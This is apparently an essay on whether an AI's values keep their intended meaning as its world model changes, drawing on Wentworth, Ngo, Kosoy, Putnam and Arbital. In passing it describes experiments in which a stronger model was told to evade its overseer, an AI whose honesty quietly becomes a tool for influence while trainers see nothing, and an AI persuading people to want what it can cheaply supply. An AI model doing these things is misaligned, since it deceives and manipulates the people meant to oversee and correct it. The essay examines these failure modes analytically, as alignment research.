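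These numbers count against the claim that the process can continue indefinitely, but they don't refute the commenter. The researchers told the stronger model to evade its overseer, whereas the commenter expects it to have good values already. The models were also much weaker than current ones, and the games measure detection, not whether values survive. In the discussion where Marks gave the thumbs-up example, Ryan Greenblatt said the process works if each generation can truly align the next. If it can only keep the next generation from causing a catastrophe while people use it, the chain may break as soon as the work becomes too hard to check.

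More recent evidence shows that AIs can at least help. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten alignment failures in other models, including deception. The agents' best method for deception beat the ideas of experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. But the results were scored with existing benchmarks and audits, so the agents were working toward standards people already knew how to state.

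An AI overseer may also share the blind spots of the model it oversees. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that the mistakes of AIs that share weights, data and training methods are likely to be more correlated than people's. If three reviewers each miss 10 percent of problems independently, all three will miss 0.1 percent of them. If the reviewers have the same blind spots, they could all miss as many as 10 percent, and a fourth reviewer with those blind spots wouldn't lower that figure.

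## Following a changed concept or keeping its intended meaning

Even an overseer without blind spots would have to decide what it means for a value to survive. One standard is that the value stays attached to its concept, whatever that concept comes to cover. A stricter standard is that the system keeps favoring what its trainers meant when they taught it the value.

By itself, the gradualist argument supports only the looser standard. In the two-unit network, training keeps honesty's value at 1 by keeping the weights aligned with the pattern for honesty. Suppose the network's concept of honesty broadens, so that true but misleading statements also produce the same pattern. The network now assigns them the same value as honest statements. The value has followed the concept exactly, and w·h is still 1, so training has no mismatch to correct. Raters could still give the misleading statements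 lower scores, but then the intended meaning is preserved by the raters' judgment, and they have to notice the problem.

Gillis accepted that values would drift in this way, but safety usually requires the stricter standard of keeping the intended meaning. People who train an AI to protect human welfare want it to keep protecting what they meant by welfare, even if its own concept shifts toward something easier to predict.

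### Three readings of "diamond"

Turner's robot did not need a definition of "diamond", but the definition can matter when a system's ontology changes. Suppose a jeweler trains a system to acquire diamonds, and every diamond in its training is a mined gem. The system later learns that diamond is a lattice of carbon atoms, that laboratories can grow gems, and that factories use diamond dust for cutting and polishing.

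At least three concepts fit everything the AI saw in training. The first is tetrahedral carbon. The *Diamond maximizer* entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, measures this by counting the carbon atoms bonded to exactly four others. The second is mined gems, and the third is whatever stones people prize. Every stone in the training data was all three, so the data can't change how likely each concept is relative to the others. If one started out twice as likely as another, it is still twice as likely after a million such stones.

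The readings give different results when the system has to choose. Suppose the same budget buys 1 gram of mined gems, 5 grams of laboratory gems or 1,000 grams of dust, and that people prize both kinds of gem equally but don't prize dust. The table shows how much value the system assigns to each purchase.

| What the system values | Mined gems | Laboratory gems | Dust | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
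| Tetrahedral carbon | 1 | 5 | 1,000 | Dust |
| Mined gems | 1 | 0 | 0 | Mined gems |
| What people prize | 1 | 5 | 0 | Laboratory gems |
| An equal mixture of all three | 1 | 3.3 | 333 | Dust |

Training would produce this mixture if all three weights started at zero and rose together. Under it, a gram of dust counts only a third as much as a gram of mined gems. But dust is so cheap that the system buys nothing else, even though two-thirds of the weight is on the jeweler's likely meanings.

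Learning chemistry in small steps wouldn't help, because no step adds evidence about what the jeweler wanted. Chemistry does make tetrahedral carbon a useful concept in the world model, because it predicts how hard a stone is and how well it conducts heat. If the value follows the most useful concept, it will tend to follow tetrahedral carbon. The reading based on what people prize carries a different risk, because the system could satisfy it by persuading people to prize dust.

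People who seem to share a value can differ in similar ways. *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* describes three people who all value honesty. One pays attention to whether they can fully endorse what they say, another to whether listeners might take it too strongly, and the third to whether rigorous evidence supports it. They may act alike for years before they face a case in which these concerns lead them to act differently.

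A value may not have a single concept to follow. *Ah Motiva 2* (tsvibt, 2025) argues that a human value is not one piece of brain, one concept or one plan. Someone who meets an old friend, for instance, may briefly feel warmth without going back to the ways they used to spend time together. If an AI's values are spread out like this, parts of the same value could follow different readings of a concept. For example, the jeweler's system might search for carbon lattices but praise only mined gems.

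### Wentworth's pointers problem

The jeweler's system has something to acquire under every interpretation, but a value may also refer to something that doesn't exist. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, considered such cases in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People want others to be happy, not just to look happy, and someone might want the same for ghosts. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do to help.

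Wentworth modeled a person as an agent that chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

E[u(Z) | a]

Here Z stands for *latent variables*, things the person doesn't observe directly but infers with their model, such as trees, cars and other people's feelings. The utility function u is defined only on these variables, and the person calculates the expectation with their own model. An AI that adopts this model will make the same mistaken predictions. But if the AI uses a better model with different variables, u may have nothing to apply to.

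Watching what people choose doesn't solve the problem, because choices depend on what people believe about the world. Wentworth imagined an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news photographs of mass graves, but doesn't notice a genocide that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that people prefer unreported genocides to reported ones. People also care about things they will never be able to check. Someone who pays to have their name engraved on a plaque on a departing spacecraft wants the plaque to stay there, even though they would never find out if a technician removed it.

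De Blanc's map was for one agent that changes its model, whereas Wentworth's problem involves a person and an AI that have different models at the same time. This difference limits what co-adaptation can achieve. Even if an AI's values kept up perfectly with its own world model, the people it serves might keep their old one, and somebody would still have to translate between the two models.

Some concepts do translate. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when a translation is guaranteed. They considered two agents that make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's variables account for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. One agent's variable Λ is then certain to be a function of the other's if it meets two conditions:

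P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The first equation means that anyone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁. The second means that either set of observations is enough to work out Λ. For example, in a gas at equilibrium, we can work out the temperature from either of two distant samples, and once we know it, we learn nothing more about one sample from the other. Any other variable that explains what the samples share must therefore contain the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell also proved that, without further assumptions, only variables that satisfy both equations have this guarantee.

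Two chips from one diamond roughly fit this pattern, because we can learn the diamond's lattice from either one. The chips don't show whether people prize the stone, though prices in two cities might. The concepts that are certain to translate therefore depend on which observations we compare, and the theorem doesn't determine which concept a value should use. The old and new models must also agree about those observations, so we can't use the observations that made the agent change its model. For many sets of observations, no variable meets the conditions even approximately. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) says that work on this subject still has too few concrete examples.

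### A family that stops believing in its ancestors' spirits

A commenter on Wentworth's post described people who justify almost all their values as ways to make their ancestors happy, and who believe the ancestors still exist and can be pleased. The commenter listed four ways these people might respond if they learned that this belief was false. One such family might tend graves, keep promises to the dead and shun a cousin who married an outsider, all for the ancestors' sake.

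| Response | What the family does |
|---|---|
| Drop the values that depended on the ancestors | Neglects the graves, breaks the promises and stops shunning the cousin |
| Keep the values without the ancestors | Carries on as before because it all seems right in itself |
| Keep the values with a more abstract idea of pleasing ancestors | Carries on as before, and decides new questions by what the dead would have wanted |
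| Keep most of the values but revise those that the belief distorted | Keeps the promises and tends the graves, but invites the cousin back |

The family meant to please real spirits, so dropping the values is most faithful to the original meaning. Adopting the more abstract idea of pleasing ancestors follows the changed concept. Many people would prefer to invite the cousin back and keep the rest, but this follows from neither standard. That choice depends on a judgment about which values the false belief had distorted.

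### Simple values that absorb older ones

Values can also change because an agent finds a simpler way to organize them. In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo defined this as an agent learning to represent its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Someone who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects on welfare, and start lying whenever that seems useful.

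Ngo thought an AI could go through a similar change. A wish for emotional connection with people and a wish to seem trustworthy might merge into a wish for influence over them. But obedience and human morality might merge into doing what people would have wanted on reflection, so the result isn't always bad.

Ngo agreed with gradualists that small gradient updates tend to change values slowly. But a slow change can keep most of an AI's goals while altering which are ends and which are means. An AI that now tells the truth only to gain influence may behave exactly as before in training, so its trainers see nothing to correct. Ngo expected early general AIs to be more conservative about their values than people are, partly because larger networks have less need to simplify. He called the whole idea very speculative.

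Thane Ruthenis, another alignment researcher, asked why an agent that wants several things would rewrite itself to want something else. On Ruthenis's account, an agent with a layered world model translates its values from one level to another without replacing them. If it cares about a detailed state x, the value of a broader state e is the average value of the detailed states that e makes likely:

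U(e) = E[u(x) | e]

Suppose an agent cares only about whether Alice and Bob are happy, and counts 1 point for each who is. Each has an 80 percent chance of being happy in a strong economy and a 50 percent chance in a weak one. The agent therefore values a strong economy at 1.6 points and a weak one at 1.0, so it works for economic growth. But it values growth only as a means to their happiness, so if it discovers a policy that would strengthen the economy and ruin Alice and Bob, it will oppose the policy.

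Ngo replied that new theories also change the lower-level concepts. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea, mixed up with their religious beliefs, that organisms suited their surroundings. Darwin's theory changed what that idea meant. Moral concepts such as lying can be equally vague, so an agent may have no precise original value to return to.

Ngo and Ruthenis discussed the example of an agent that wants a particular gear to turn once a minute. Ruthenis saw no reason for this value to change when the agent learns what the rest of the machine does. Ngo answered that the agent might have to decide whether a gear with replaced parts was still the same gear, or whose clock should measure the minute. Ruthenis classed these as ontological crises, separate from translation, and held that a value wouldn't change if its concepts were accurate and it conflicted with nothing else. Ngo agreed, but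 thought every agent's ontology is incomplete.

Ruthenis is right that a better model doesn't force an agent to turn a means into an end. If the jeweler's system used tetrahedral carbon only as a clue to finding mined gems, it would ignore the dust. But it would have to keep the original value and go on checking plans against it. Ruthenis says people fail to do this because they never stop learning their values. Gradualists rely on the same kind of continual learning, so they can't assume a trained network will keep its ends and means apart.

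### Words whose meaning depends on the world

Philosophers of language suggest one way to reconcile the two standards. Putnam (1973) imagined Twin Earth, a planet almost identical to ours. In Middlebury Prism's retelling, *What is the meaning of “meaning”?*, the lakes there contain a liquid with the chemical formula XYZ that looks just like water, and the inhabitants call it "water". Putnam argued that their word means something different from ours, even when speakers on both planets are in the same state of mind, because its meaning depends partly on what is in the lakes.

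Saul Kripke made a similar argument about gold. People identify gold by features such as its color, but they can be wrong about those features, and a different substance can have all of them. On this view, known as externalism, a word can refer to a kind of thing whose nature its users don't know. The view is now so widely accepted that the philosopher Sawyer remarked, "We're all externalists now" (quoted in the New Statesman, 2025).

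If values work the same way, the jeweler's system valued carbon lattices all along and learned through chemistry what it had been valuing. Following the changed concept would then be the same as keeping its intended meaning. A commenter on Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* expected something like this. The commenter thought that an AI with a new theory of physics could relearn what a programmer is through the same process it first learned from, but that its beliefs about the word would more likely adjust automatically.

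But any sample belongs to many kinds. The jeweler's stones are carbon lattices, gems and luxury goods. Philosophers call this the *qua problem*, and some solve it by using a description to help pick out the kind. For the diamonds, that means asking again what the jeweler had in mind.

People may also value something without caring which kind it is. If XYZ quenched thirst, a thirsty visitor to Twin Earth would be glad to drink it, even though it isn't water. Putnam's theory is about what words refer to, and a person can know what "diamond" refers to and still want only mined gems. The approach is most promising for values about natural substances, and much less so for welfare or fairness, which may have no hidden nature that settles difficult cases. Even for substances, *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that Putnam's view of Twin Earth needs Kripke's claims about essences, which Putnam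 later rejected.

### Judging everything in the original ontology

A designer could instead require an AI to evaluate everything in the ontology it started with. Arbital describes how a crude version would fail. An agent considers only universes made of classical atoms and tries to maximize the amount of diamond, defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Then it sees the results of quantum experiments. The simplest explanation it can consider is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. The agent then ignores the diamonds we can see and tries to make more outside the supposed simulation.

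This agent had to believe its original ontology as well as judge by it. In a review of *The Pointers Problem*, Vanessa Kosoy proposed a way to separate the two. The agent may adopt any new model that comes with a map ι from its states to those of the original ontology. If r gives the reward for each original state, then the reward for a new state s is

r(ι(s))

The map serves the same purpose as de Blanc's φ, but the agent considers only models that have such a map. Many different models can fit the original ontology because it doesn't specify much of how the world works.

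Kosoy's proposal would preserve intended meaning as far as the original ontology can express it. But the jeweler's system might have started with only two categories, gems and other stones. A map must put laboratory diamonds in one of them, and two maps that disagree about which could fit the observations equally well. The proposal leaves open how an agent should learn under such ambiguity. A fixed ontology can also preserve a mistake. If the original concept of a person left some people out, an AI that always judged by it could never correct the omission.

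### When a change of meaning is moral learning

Some changes of meaning improve a value. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* describes hypothetical people who value warmth for its own sake and then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. It recommends that they go on valuing warmth rather than decide that the world contains no real warmth. By default, if one thing turns out to consist of another, the second inherits the first one's value.

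The default doesn't cover every case. If people had valued the heat of fires and the heat of chili peppers as one thing, they would have to decide whether to keep valuing both after learning that they differ. If they had come to believe that heat is good because of a fluid called caloric, they shouldn't look for the most similar fluid once scientists show that caloric doesn't exist. Arbital suggests going back to the feeling about warmth that came before the theory. Similarly, after losing faith, a believer whose morality rested on God's commands could start again from the moral feelings behind the belief.

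This suggests accepting changes that remove a factual mistake, but that rule can also discard values worth keeping. Arbital notes that the Christian belief in equal souls created by God helped people oppose slavery. Someone who gave up that belief would still want to oppose slavery.

Facts may also leave a moral question open. Once people learn that minds are made of parts, they can ask how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some human mental abilities but not recursive language. They could all agree about chimpanzee brains and still disagree on the answer. An AI that held strictly to a concept of persons as humans would exclude chimpanzees before anyone had considered the question. The stricter standard is therefore more plausible if it is based on what people would accept, on reflection, as a continuation of what they meant.

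### Who decides

Experts can settle part of the question. Putnam pointed out that many people use a word while relying on a few who can tell what it applies to, which he called the division of linguistic labor. A gemologist can tell a jeweler whether a stone is diamond, but has no special authority on whether laboratory diamonds are worth wanting.

An AI could ask its programmers which meaning to follow, as long as it can still identify them. Arbital describes an AI that might not be able to, because its goals describe programmers as made of carbon atoms and its world model now contains only quantum fields. If the AI asks nobody and receives no useful feedback, its own learning determines which meaning it follows by default.

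The commenter who gave the example of ancestor worship thought that nobody should impose an answer from outside, because people constantly revise their ontologies and an AI could learn which ways of revising them they endorse. Wentworth agreed that the best solution would include this, but expected a general method of matching concepts to handle most cases and report an error for the rest, such as ghosts. Combining the two seems better than using either alone, because an AI would have a default for heat but would have to consult people about ghosts or chimpanzees.

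The timing of their approval also matters. Arbital considers letting one person see where different ways of extending human values would lead and choose between them, but raises the objection that the ancient Greeks might have recoiled from a future in which people cared so little for glorious death in battle. Earlier generations with a veto can block moral learning. Approval from later generations is weak evidence that a value has survived, because an AI may have shaped what they want by then, just as the jeweler's system could persuade people to prize dust. People would therefore have to judge each change while they can still understand the alternatives and before the AI has much influence over their preferences.
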